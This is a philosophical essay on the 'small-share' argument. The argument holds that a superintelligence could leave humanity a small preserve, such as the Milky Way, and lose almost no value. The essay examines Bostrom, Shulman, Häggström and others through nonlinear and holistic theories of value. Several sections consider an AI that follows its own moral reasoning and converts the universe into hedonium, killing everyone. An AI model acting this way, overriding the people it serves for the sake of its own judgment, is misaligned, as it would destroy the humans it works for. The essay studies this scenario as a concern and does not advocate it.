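# Does protecting humanity cost only a small share of value? Nonlinear and holistic theories of value

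## What is the small-share argument for protecting humanity?

The small-share argument, from the ethics of advanced artificial intelligence, holds that a civilization could protect humanity while giving up only a small share of the moral value it could otherwise create. Suppose that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could put most of the reachable universe to its best use. That use is unlikely to be human life, since other arrangements of matter might yield far more happiness, or far more of whatever else matters, from the same energy. Someone who cared only about the total might conclude that humanity should be replaced. The argument replies that people could live superbly on a tiny portion of the resources, and the rest would still supply nearly all the possible value.

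Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this reply in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he and his colleague Carl Shulman quantified it in 2020. Whether they are right depends on one's axiology, one's theory of which outcomes are better than others and by how much. If twice the resources make twice the value, the reply seems to follow from simple arithmetic. But value may, for example, level off as resources grow, or depend partly on how the parts of a world fit together.

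The argument relies on the size of the universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) put the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, at about 10¹³ stars and supposed that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans. One star would be enough for everyone now alive, and the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. The numbers are larger still for simulated minds on star-powered computers. With these, Bostrom estimates that each century's delay in settling the supercluster forfeits about 10³⁸ possible lives. Almost anything that eight billion people could want for themselves is tiny compared with these totals.

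### Rightness, permissibility and the Milky Way

Bostrom reached the idea while considering the practical question of what final goal designers should give a machine that may become too powerful to correct. One candidate was *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine do what humanity would want if people were better informed and closer to what they wish to be. Bostrom also considered two moral goals.

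Under *moral rightness*, the AI does whatever is morally right, using its superior reasoning to work out what that is. The designers then need not decide whose wishes count or how much agreement among them to require, and the AI would act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be odious. The obvious weakness is that philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, but Bostrom thought it a more fundamental problem that the right act might be terrible for human beings.

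*Moral permissibility* is less demanding than moral rightness. The AI chooses the morally permissible action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer, and it shuts itself down if it finds that the instruction has no clear meaning or that there are no moral truths to follow. How well this protects humanity depends on which ethical theory is true. Human preferences can determine most of what the AI does if an act is permissible whenever it respects a few basic constraints. They can determine almost nothing if only the best act is permissible, and the AI then behaves much as it would under moral rightness.

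Bostrom's example is hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an act is right, and permissible, only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew this theory to be true might convert the whole accessible universe into *hedonium*, Shulman's word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It would do this by building computers and running pleasurable experiences on them. Human brains, even simulated ones, are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI would have no reason to keep any, and everybody would probably die. According to the theory, the AI would have acted rightly, whichever of the two goals its designers had chosen.

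Bostrom pointed out that people would lose more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, since a friendly superintelligence could give them lives far longer and richer than any so far. He then proposed a compromise in which the AI turns everything into hedonium except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, while humans and other animals could thrive in the preserve, in civilizations that last for billions of years. The AI would achieve "a nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)", and humanity would lose far less.

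Bostrom leaned towards this option himself, and conceded that anyone who prefers it does not put moral permissibility above every other consideration. He thought one could prefer it and still give morality great weight. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, rejected this, arguing that the other galaxies are the same whichever option one picks. Bostrom also had a purely moral reason for aiming lower. If people would never accept the morally best plan because it demands too much of them, promoting a near-ideal plan that has a real chance may do more good.

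### Three ways of dividing the universe

The case for hedonium rests on hedonism, a contentious theory of the good. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argued that on most popular accounts of well-being, digital minds could become *super-beneficiaries*, beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Anyone with the hardware can copy software in moments. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its designers might also give it pleasures as intense as the worst pain. Shulman and Bostrom found similar possibilities on theories that locate well-being in satisfied desires, or in goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A simple utilitarian therefore has a case for handing everything to the digital minds even if hedonism is false.

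They compared three policies:

- (A) all resources go to humans;
- (B) all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On a total utilitarian view, where the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A.

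The first figure follows by simple proportion from the utilitarian's own premises. The second is a judgement, supported by the claim that digital minds would create wealth many orders of magnitude beyond today's, so that a ten-thousandth of it would still make every human being extremely rich. The judgement assumes that people benefit less and less from each further increase in wealth. Bostrom was unsure of this in 2003. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, but added that advanced technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers with no sharp decline in the benefit. If so, a human being might find C a good deal worse than A. But the small-share argument is about the utilitarian's sacrifice in moving from B to C, which would be no larger.

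Shulman and Bostrom recommended making C more likely and both A and B less likely, partly as a hedge against moral error and partly because people hold many different moral views and will have to strike a bargain. They wanted the bargain to include safeguards against the ultra-efficient production of misery, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. They thought describing a good compromise would be easier than building an arrangement in which neither side later tramples on the other.

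*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the three policies and tentatively lists some minimums for humanity, each with a weaker case than the one before: everybody should have access to a fantastically good life; everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, provided no extraterrestrials have a claim to them; and existing humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, for instance 10%. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to about eight parts in a million, which is well below the human share in policy C. Ten percent is a thousand times the share in policy C and, on a utilitarian count, could sacrifice up to a tenth of all achievable value, so nobody can defend that figure on the grounds that the share is small.

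### Share, loss and the shape of value

The *preserve* is the region, with its resources, that a civilization leaves to humanity instead of optimizing for the best overall outcome. Its *share*, s, is its fraction of all the resources the civilization could use; in policy C, s is 0.0001. The *fractional loss*, L, is the fraction of the best achievable value that is lost because the preserve exists. If the best possible universe is worth 100 and the best one containing a preserve is worth 97, L is 3%. The formula relating L to s depends on the axiology, because s measures resources and L measures value.

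Value is *linear* if it rises in proportion to well-used resources, so that two galaxies of hedonium are worth twice as much as one. It is *concave* if it rises more slowly as resources are added. If value were proportional to the square root of resources, for example, four galaxies would be worth only twice as much as one. Value is *bounded* if it can never exceed some fixed limit. Concave value need not be bounded, since the square root of resources can grow without limit. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond. On a bounded view with a low limit, that society might be more than half as good as the best possible universe.

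Value is *separable* if the ranking of options in one region does not depend on what exists elsewhere. For example, if a planet of happy people in the Andromeda galaxy is better than a barren one, it is better whatever is happening in the Milky Way. Value is *holistic* if it depends on how the parts of a whole relate to each other, and not only on the parts themselves. For someone who values diversity, a universe of identical lives could be poor even if each life is perfect on its own.

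Moorhouse and MacAskill use "separable" in a stricter sense, in which each parcel of resources must contribute to value independently. At large scales, only linear views meet this condition. The weaker sense concerns only rankings, so it also allows concave views. For example, if value is the square root of total happiness, a happier planet still ranks above a less happy one regardless of how happy other planets are, although the size of the improvement depends on how much happiness already exists.

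### How small is small?

The preserves in this literature differ enormously in size.

| Preserve | Share of resources (s) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 10⁻⁴ | the 0.01% for humans in Shulman and Bostrom |
| The Milky Way, by the count of affectable galaxies | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | one galaxy in 20 billion, from Moorhouse and MacAskill |
| The Milky Way, by Bostrom's count | about 10⁻¹¹ | one galaxy in a hundred billion |
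| One star system | about 10⁻²² | one star in 10²², from the same essay as the 20 billion galaxies |

The affectable universe is the part that a civilization starting from Earth could ever influence. It is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for any signal or rocket to reach them. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) estimates that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, out of about 6 × 10²² in the currently observable universe. It also puts the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe at around 170 billion, so Bostrom's hundred billion is closer to the number of galaxies people can see than to the number they can reach. The essays in *better futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought, use a figure of 10²² stars for the affectable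 universe, five times the estimate in *A Map of the Universe*. A factor of five hardly matters for a share this small. Counting galaxies or stars is also only a rough way to measure resources, since some are much larger than others.

The differences between the rows matter more. Policy C is by far the most generous, since 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies. A single star system, with a share of 10⁻²², is eighteen orders of magnitude smaller. Some objections to the small-share argument may succeed against two million galaxies but fail against one star system. An objection that succeeds even against one star system can hardly be about the size of the share.

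### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has more premises than its defenders usually state.

1. A civilization will be able to use resources on the scale of billions of galaxies.
2. Humanity can flourish in a preserve whose share of those resources, s, is minute.
3. The civilization will put everything outside the preserve to the best available use.
4. *Hidden:* value does not drop sharply when the civilization withholds the last sliver of resources.
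5. *Hidden:* the preserve adds no weighty harm.
6. *Hidden:* the preserve does not lower the value of the rest.
7. Therefore the fractional loss, L, is minute as well.

For a total utilitarian, premise 4 holds automatically. The last ten-thousandth of the resources is worth a ten-thousandth of the value, and happy people in the preserve would make up for some of that loss, so L is slightly below s. The premise fails if value jumps at a threshold near the top, as it does for a collector who values a full set of stamps far more than a set with one missing. If half of all possible value came only with the complete conversion of the universe, a preserve of one star system would mean losing 50% of that value.

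Shulman and Bostrom came close to stating premise 5 when they observed that humanity can thrive without producing superhumanly bad lives. This is possible but not guaranteed. People left to run their own region might tolerate suffering that an optimizer would have abolished, whether in themselves, in animals, or in digital minds under their control. For a total utilitarian, ordinary suffering in a small region subtracts little from an immense sum. On other theories of value, it may matter far more than the region's size suggests.

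Premise 6 concerns effects across the border. The inhabitants of the preserve might start a war, or each side might devote many resources to guarding against the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a larger civilization might also get more value out of each unit of resources through specialization and trade, in which case withholding a region would make the rest a little less productive. They assume, however, that such gains have levelled off at cosmic scales. If value is holistic, a preserve could also change what distant galaxies contribute to the whole merely by existing alongside them.

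## Is a small fraction of value a small loss?

Even if all its premises are true, the small-share argument shows only that the fractional loss, L, is close to zero. A loss that is a tiny proportion of the total can still be a terrible thing to choose. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made this point in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He imagined Bostrom writing the last lines of the superintelligence's code and having to choose between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one made of hedonium except for the Milky Way.

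Häggström treats the decision as a choice between two uses of one galaxy, since the other galaxies are the same either way. By his illustrative numbers, the preserve might hold 10²⁴ beings who thrive for trillions of years, and hedonium would replace them with 10⁴⁵ who are happier still for about as long. Choosing the preserve would mean that, for every being in it, 10²¹ others would never exist. Häggström asks whether that choice would not be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth, and how it could be consistent with giving morality great weight.

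His ratio may be too high. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) reports estimates that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ biological lives per century or 10³⁴ digital ones, a ratio of a billion to one. But that is still large enough for the objection, which needs only a very large ratio.

### The murder comparison

In a footnote, Häggström compares the appeal to fractions with justifying a murder on the grounds that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Nobody thinks the number of survivors makes a murder nearly harmless, yet a murder is proportionally about fourteen times as large a loss as one galaxy in a hundred billion. One person in seven billion is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity, while the one galaxy is 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies.

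Murder is not much like setting aside a preserve for humanity, because a murderer kills someone who exists and has a right to live, whereas the beings missing from the preserve never exist. Full conversion is closer to murder, since it would probably kill everyone now alive. But the comparison is good enough for Häggström's purpose, which is only to discredit the excuse that a loss is acceptable because it is a small fraction of the total.

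A case without killing raises the same doubt. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) examines *comparative satisficing*, the view that an act is good enough if it achieves a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make. If many people are in pain and you could relieve all of them without giving anything up, this view implies that you do no wrong by helping only a reasonable percentage of them. Hurka finds that unacceptable, which seems right.

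Hurka's example stipulates that helping requires no sacrifice, whereas if the last galaxy were given up, human beings would lose their lives and everything they might have become. This is a serious reason for keeping it, but the reason concerns humanity's loss and would be just as serious if the universe contained only ten galaxies.

### What the other galaxies have to do with it

Häggström's objection depends on separability, which implies that if hedonium is the better use of a lone galaxy, it is also the better use of the last one. To conclude that the loss is as vast as it would be in an otherwise empty universe, he has to assume a stricter kind of separability, in which each region adds its own amount of value. Total utilitarianism has both kinds.

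The assumption has independent support. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) discuss a well-known objection to average utilitarianism, the theory that a population is better the higher its average well-being. On that theory, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their well-being affects whether a happy child raises or lowers the average. They find it equally implausible that the child's value should depend on aliens in a galaxy too distant to contact within a lifetime. Anyone who wants each life to count separately in this way, and who accepts a few further conditions (for example, that it makes no difference which person has which life), must adopt a theory that adds lives up, such as total utilitarianism.

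Tarsney and colleagues do not think the Egyptian case forces anyone to go quite that far. An egalitarian might care about inequality only between people who trade with each other or share a political community. This view is not separable, but it does not make ancient Egypt relevant to whether someone should have children today. Whether the hedonium galaxies are relevant to the preserve might then depend on whether the two trade or share a political community.

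This is a problem for the small-share argument. If value is linear and separable, L is easy to calculate and roughly equals s, but the other galaxies have no bearing on the choice, so it is unclear why anyone should care about the fraction. If value is not separable, the other galaxies can have a bearing on the choice, but L may be far from s.

A loss can be a small share of total value and still be very large in absolute terms. Suppose a hundred billion galaxies could each hold 10⁴⁵ blissful beings, but one is made a preserve for 10²⁴ people who are half as well off.

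| How value depends on well-being | Fractional loss (L) from the same preserve |
|---|---|
| Total | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average | about 5 × 10⁻³³ |
| Level of the worst-off being | 50% |

On the average view, the loss is far smaller than the share because so few of the universe's inhabitants live in the preserve. If only the worst-off being counts, the size of the preserve makes no difference. These views may disagree less if the population elsewhere is very large, since Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many non-additive theories then come to agree with additive ones.

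Even for a total utilitarian, the fraction of value lost depends on the total used for comparison. Greaves and MacAskill call an option "near-best" if it achieves most of the largest benefit available. The preserve easily meets this standard when the choice concerns the whole universe. But if the AI converts the other galaxies first and decides about the Milky Way last, the preserve achieves only about 10⁻²¹ of the benefit still available, although the final result is the same. A hundred billion claimants could also each ask for one galaxy on the grounds that it is only 10⁻¹¹ of the total, and together they would take everything.

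Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related difficulty when they discuss how to compare moral theories. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had supposed. Anyone who measures value as a fraction of the best achievable future would have had to lower the value of every familiar option accordingly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd to give a theory less weight in decisions because of such news. The same problem applies to the preserve. Before the discovery, exempting the Milky Way would have meant giving up nearly everything, but the discovery didn't change the number of beings who might have lived there, which was still 10⁴⁵.

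### Defining value by gambles

A fraction of value makes sense only if value has a scale. Counting happy beings provides one for a total utilitarian, but not for someone who cares about justice or beauty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a more general method, which derives quantities of value from rankings of gambles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to moral views that rank all *prospects*, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking has to satisfy four conditions:

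- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B, it is also better than everything worse than B.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both A and B does not change which is better.

Any such ranking determines a numerical scale except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature. On the scale used in the Forethought series, human extinction with no morally valuable successor has value 0, and the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, has value 1. A footnote in the series defines the values in between. If a future F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction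 otherwise, then F has value p.

If full conversion is the best feasible future, with value 1, and ending up with nothing has value 0, then a universe with a preserve has value 1 − L. Accepting the preserve is therefore exactly as bad as converting everything with a risk L of ending up with nothing. For a total utilitarian and a preserve the size of the Milky Way, that risk is 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. A hundred billion galaxies could hold 10⁵⁶ beings, so a 10⁻¹¹ chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10⁴⁵, the number one galaxy could hold.

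A risk of one in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹) is about the risk of dying from an eight-metre drive, based on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of about one in a million for a 500-mile drive. They also suggest, as a lower bound, that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, $1,000 would have a 10⁻¹¹ chance of averting one, which would make up for the loss of the Milky Way.

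But this equivalence can support either side. One person will conclude that losing a galaxy matters little. Another will conclude that $1,000 spent on AI safety is worth as much as 10⁴⁵ blissful lives, and that most people's spending is morally outrageous. The gambles establish that a certain loss and a risk are equally bad, but leave open whether either is small. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, which is a reason not to dismiss a probability of 10⁻¹¹ because it feels negligible. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on demanding views, a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still be worth less than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction. So a low fraction of the possible value can still be a great deal, and losing that much could presumably be dreadful.

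The method is more useful when the outcome is uncertain. Häggström's programmer has complete control and picks a world, but Bostrom noted that in practice a near-ideal plan may be more likely to succeed than an ideal one. If the preserve raises the probability that the other galaxies go well by much more than one in a hundred billion, a total utilitarian should prefer it, whether or not he thinks a small fraction of value is a small loss. For policy C, the threshold is about one in ten thousand. Because the required improvement is so small, Bostrom's practical case is much stronger than it looks.

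### Must one produce the best?

Häggström makes a charge of immorality, but choosing a worse outcome is not always wrong. Perhaps nobody has a duty to fill a galaxy with happy beings, however many there could be. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the principle that one ought to do whatever is best when enough value is at stake.

In one of the cases, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Many people think that one should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers would miss the match. Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, the outcome would be better if the match went on, because enough small pleasures can outweigh one great pain. If both claims are right, one may choose the worse outcome however much value is at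 stake. The case does not apply directly to the preserve, though, because each viewer would lose only an hour of football, while each missing being would lose a whole blissful existence.

Mogensen's other proposal fits better. On the *Non-Requiring View*, a happy life makes the world better, and the prospect of creating one can justify an act but never make it obligatory. This would explain why a couple may have a child they know will be happy, at some cost to others, and may also decide not to. If someone may decline to produce the better outcome once, she may decline every time she faces the same choice, and the total value she forgoes can grow without limit. Häggström's 10⁴⁵ beings would then be a reason for conversion, but no number of such beings would make it obligatory.

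Greaves and MacAskill object that this sort of reasoning would also undercut the case for climate policy. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and climate policy will affect which people those are, yet governments plainly ought to act. The objection is strong when the choice is between better and worse lives for a similar number of people. It is weaker in the case of the preserve, where most of the loss consists of beings who never come into existence. Someone can believe we have a duty to leave future generations a decent climate without believing we have a duty to make them as numerous as possible.

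So the Non-Requiring View may well permit the preserve, but on the same grounds it would permit a preserve of any size, even all hundred billion galaxies. It also doesn't clearly forbid conversion, since it allows that happy lives can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. Ruling out killing everyone takes a separate appeal to people's rights. The version that Mogensen develops to match common intuitions does require us not to create lives that are not worth living.

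Hurka defends a different limit for values such as pleasure. He finds it plausible that once people are reasonably happy, nobody has to make them happier, just as nobody has to fetch a chocolate bar for someone who has eaten a good lunch. This *absolute-level* satisficing would also help protect humanity, again regardless of what fraction of value is at stake. But he does not extend it to goods such as knowledge and achievement. He thinks a Bach who could pass any reasonable threshold with little effort should still develop his talent as far as possible. This limit would therefore offer little protection if the AI wanted the last galaxy for great music and science.

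*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the reasons for choosing the best option can be decisive even if doing so isn't a duty, and that good people want to act well, not merely to avoid wrongdoing. Häggström's programmer could be within his rights and still have made a very bad choice.

### How much weight is "great weight"?

Bostrom gave morality great weight but not absolute priority. Someone can take morality very seriously in this way and still protect humanity. Suppose she cares ten billion times as much about the universe reaching its full value as about humanity surviving. Giving up 10⁻¹¹ of that value is then a tenth as bad to her as losing humanity, so she will keep the preserve.

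The same choice can also be described by counting beings. If she keeps the preserve for the sake of the eight billion people alive today, she is putting them ahead of 10⁴⁵ others, and counting each person for more than 10³⁵ hedonium minds. Described this way, she hardly seems to care about morality at all. But both descriptions fit the same preference, and for a total utilitarian they are equally accurate. Bostrom's claim is therefore coherent, but the fraction alone cannot show that his description is the right one.

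Häggström admits that he shares the preference for the preserve. He does not know what he would do in the programmer's place, and thinks he might even fall for the argument from fractions.

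## Does the argument need value to be linear in resources?

Someone who accepts the argument from fractions must still estimate the fraction correctly. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its surroundings and optimizing the rest of the accessible cosmos. Like Bostrom, they infer from counts of stars and galaxies that those who want to optimize everything might lose extremely little. They intend the proposal to suit a range of ethical theories. But their figures are shares of matter, which are guaranteed to equal shares of value only if value is linear in resources.

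To see what the shape of value does on its own, assume that the preserve is worth nothing and has no effect on the rest of the universe. (Harms inside it could make it worse than nothing, which is a separate problem.) Let total resources be 1, and let V(R) be the value of the best possible use of an amount R. A civilization with a preserve has 1 − s to work with, so the fractional loss is

L(s) = 1 − V(1 − s) / V(1).

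If value is linear, V(1 − s) is simply (1 − s) times V(1), and L = s.

### Diminishing returns

The graph of a concave function never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Suppose that no resources means no value, so V(0) = 0, and draw the line from there to V(1). The curve is on or above the line at 1 − s, which gives a one-line proof:

V(1 − s) ≥ (1 − s)·V(1) + s·V(0) = (1 − s)·V(1), and therefore L ≤ s.

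If returns diminish, the last ten-thousandth of the resources adds the least value, so giving it up loses no more value than giving up an average ten-thousandth would.

The proof covers bounded theories as long as they are concave. For example, V = R/(R + K) approaches a limit of 1 and is halfway there when R = K. The loss is then about s × K/(1 + K). If K = 1, using the entire universe gets only halfway to the limit, and the loss is half the preserve's share. If K = 0.01, the loss is about a hundredth of the preserve's share, or one part in a million under policy C. For someone who thinks that a happy civilization around one star is already halfway to the limit, K is about 10⁻²² and the loss under policy C is about 10⁻²⁶.

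Concavity also partly answers Häggström's objection that the last galaxy is worth as much as it would be if it were the only one. On a concave theory, the last galaxy is worth less. With K = 0.01, the first galaxy a civilization converts adds about ten thousand times as much value as the last. The other galaxies therefore make the preserve matter less in absolute terms, not only as a proportion of a larger total. But the same reasoning weakens the case for converting those other galaxies. If one star system gets halfway to the limit, everything beyond it can add at most the other half, so there was never much reason to sacrifice humanity for it.

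Even a total utilitarian might face diminishing returns in practice. A footnote in the Forethought series lists three goals that could matter more to such a person than filling the reachable universe with happiness: maximizing the chance of producing infinite value, trading with whoever might be running our world as a simulation, and *acausal trade*, in which civilizations that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. A sensible civilization would start with the most promising method or partner for each goal, so later resources would achieve less. The footnote adds that returns may not diminish if infinite value is possible and more of it is better. If they do diminish, L is below s for the utilitarian as well.

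### Increasing returns

The proof fails if value grows faster than resources, because the last ten-thousandth of resources is then the most valuable. If value is V = Rᵏ, where R is resources and k = 1 is the linear case, then giving up a share s of resources loses a share L = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ of value, which rises with k.

With k = 2, doubling the resources quadruples the value. That is far from linear, but it only raises the loss under policy C from 0.01% of all value to 0.02%. k would have to be about 6,900 for policy C to lose half of all value, and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a preserve the size of the Milky Way to do so.

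An exponent of 6,900 implies that a civilization with 1% more resources could create about 10³⁰ times as much value. Cities are a standard example of increasing returns, and their exponents are only slightly above 1. *Wandering in cities* (2015) collects US measurements in which total wages grow with population to the power of 1.12, economic output to the power of 1.13 and new patents to the power of 1.27. If cosmic value grew with resources to the power of 1.27, as patents do with population, policy C would reduce it by 0.0127%.

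Increasing returns may also fade as groups get larger. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) examines teams writing open-source software and finds that the exponent falls, on average, as projects grow. These results concern output, and a civilization might get some similar gain from pooling its resources, but they at least show what increasing returns look like when measured.

The general rule uses a concept from economics. The *elasticity* of value is the percentage by which value rises when resources rise by 1%. At full resources it equals V′(1)/V(1), the slope of the curve divided by its height. For a small preserve and a reasonably smooth curve,

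L ≈ s × (elasticity of V at full resources).

Linear value has an elasticity of 1, and Rᵏ has an elasticity of k. The square root of resources has an elasticity of ½, so the fraction of value lost is half the preserve's share of resources. The bounded example has an elasticity of K/(1 + K), the factor that appeared above. A theory can therefore be far from linear and still imply a tiny loss. The loss is large only if the theory's elasticity near full resources is comparable to 1/s, which is ten thousand for policy C and a hundred billion for the Milky Way.

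### Thresholds and cliffs

The rule relies on the slope of the curve at full resources, so it can miss a steep drop just below that point. For example, value might follow an S-shaped curve such as V = Rⁿ/(Rⁿ + Tⁿ), where T is the midpoint of the rise and n sets how steep it is. If the midpoint is at half of all resources and n is 10, the curve is nearly flat by the end, and giving up the last ten-thousandth of resources loses about one part in a million of the value. If the midpoint is instead at 99.995% and n is 100,000, nearly all of the rise happens within the last ten-thousandth. Policy C then loses 99% of the value, although the elasticity at full resources would predict a loss of only about 7%.

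| Value as a function of resources | Loss from policy C (s = 10⁻⁴) | Loss from a Milky Way preserve (s = 10⁻¹¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, R/(R + 0.01) | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹³ |
| Square root of R | 0.005% | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Linear | 0.01% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| R² | 0.02% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| R¹⁰⁰ | 1% | 10⁻⁹ |
| R to the power of 6,900 | 50% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| S-shaped, rising around 50% | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹³ |
| S-shaped, rising around 99.995% | 99% | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

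A threshold is the extreme case, in which value jumps all at once. If half of all value arrives only when a civilization uses more than 1 − s of its resources, setting aside a share s for the preserve loses at least half of all value, however small s is. If the jump comes at a lower level of use, the preserve doesn't prevent it. So the question is whether anything could put a threshold in the last share s.

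It is hard to think of a reason why a threshold of quantity would fall just below full use of the resources a civilization can reach. The thresholds that people can give reasons for are low, such as enough speakers to keep a language alive or enough researchers to sustain a science. Higher ones are conceivable, such as a computation that needs the energy of a billion galaxies. But the amount a civilization can reach depends on when it sets out, how fast its ships are and how quickly space expands, and none of these affects how much energy the computation needs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two amounts agreed to within one part in ten thousand, let alone one in a hundred billion. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between zero and full use, the chance of its falling in the last fraction s would be s.

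Projects that come in large units raise a similar worry. Suppose the best use of resources is to build structures that each take 10% of them. Ten fit exactly, so even a tiny preserve for humanity leaves room for only nine. But if each structure takes 7%, fourteen fit and 2% is left over. Humanity could live in that 2%, and the builders would lose nothing under policy C. An exact fit is again a coincidence unless the builders chose the size of the structures, in which case they could have planned from the start to use only 99.99% of resources.

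Only a threshold at exactly 100% would not be a coincidence, because someone might value completeness for its own sake, as the stamp collector does. But no real civilization would use all of its resources, since some of its machines would fail and some of its plans would be slightly wrong. If it was going to waste a billionth of the universe anyway, it would lose the bonus for completeness even without the preserve. The view is more plausible if the whole is spoiled by deliberately leaving out a region rather than by using less matter. But then the objection is about the pattern of the universe, not about how value grows with resources.

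### Giant minds

The most serious reason to expect steeply increasing returns is that a mind's capacity for welfare may grow faster than the resources it needs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a scale of digital minds, from ones as simple as an insect's, or even a thermostat's, to ones that do more computation than all of present-day humanity. Both resource use and capacity for welfare rise along this scale. The greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship had a threshold or kink near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a somewhat unlikely coincidence.

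Total value across the universe can be linear in resources even if each mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, because a civilization with twice the resources can build twice as many tiny minds. Total value grows faster than resources only if a single mind can keep getting more efficient at producing welfare until it uses all the resources.

Experts disagree about whether large minds would be efficient. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked what share of digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first such mind is created, would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Some respondents doubted that such large minds would exist so soon, and some doubted that capacity for welfare grows even linearly with computing power.

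At least one detailed theory of consciousness allows for returns far steeper than any in the table. *Integrated information theory* measures the quantity of consciousness in a system by how much its parts do together that they could not do separately. It counts the causal roles that groups of units play and the overlaps between those roles, called relations. A system of N units has almost 2ᴺ groups, and any collection of groups may form a relation, so the number of possible relations is roughly 2 to the power of 2ᴺ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, derive an upper bound on the total that grows at about this rate. Removing one unit reduces such a number to roughly its square root. Ten units allow about 10³⁰⁸ possible relations, and nine allow about 10¹⁵⁴.

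Suppose that value is proportional to this quantity and that a civilization can build one mind out of all its resources. Then setting aside nearly any preserve for humanity, even a single planet, could mean forgoing almost all the possible value. This is a counterexample to the small-share argument, and it doesn't depend on a threshold happening to lie in a particular place.

It depends on several other things. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi derive a ceiling on integrated information and show that systems fall short of it, because groups that share units can't all reach their individual maximums. Integrated information theory is about how much consciousness there is, and it is a further assumption that twice as much consciousness is twice as good. The mind also has to be a single integrated whole. According to the theory, ordinary computers and large systems with fault lines break up into many small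 units, each with very little consciousness.

A mind the size of the universe would certainly have internal divisions, because signals would take so long to cross it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviews the physical limits on very large thinking machines, including limits on their size, energy use and internal communication. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the time its components take for one step of processing. In a human brain, signals take up to about 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a signal takes up to about ten steps to arrive. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. A galaxy-sized mind with the same ratio would need 10,000 years for each step, and would take about three quadrillion years to live through the equivalent of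 a human century. Between distant galaxies the delays are much longer, and the expansion of space eventually cuts off contact.

If minds have a maximum size, returns become roughly linear again above that size. Suppose the largest practical mind fills one galaxy and 20 billion similar galaxies are within reach. Doubling the number of galaxies then doubles the number of minds. A preserve of one star system might ruin the mind in its own galaxy, but the loss would be at most one mind in 20 billion, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. This loss is hundreds of billions of times the preserve's share of resources, but it is still negligible.

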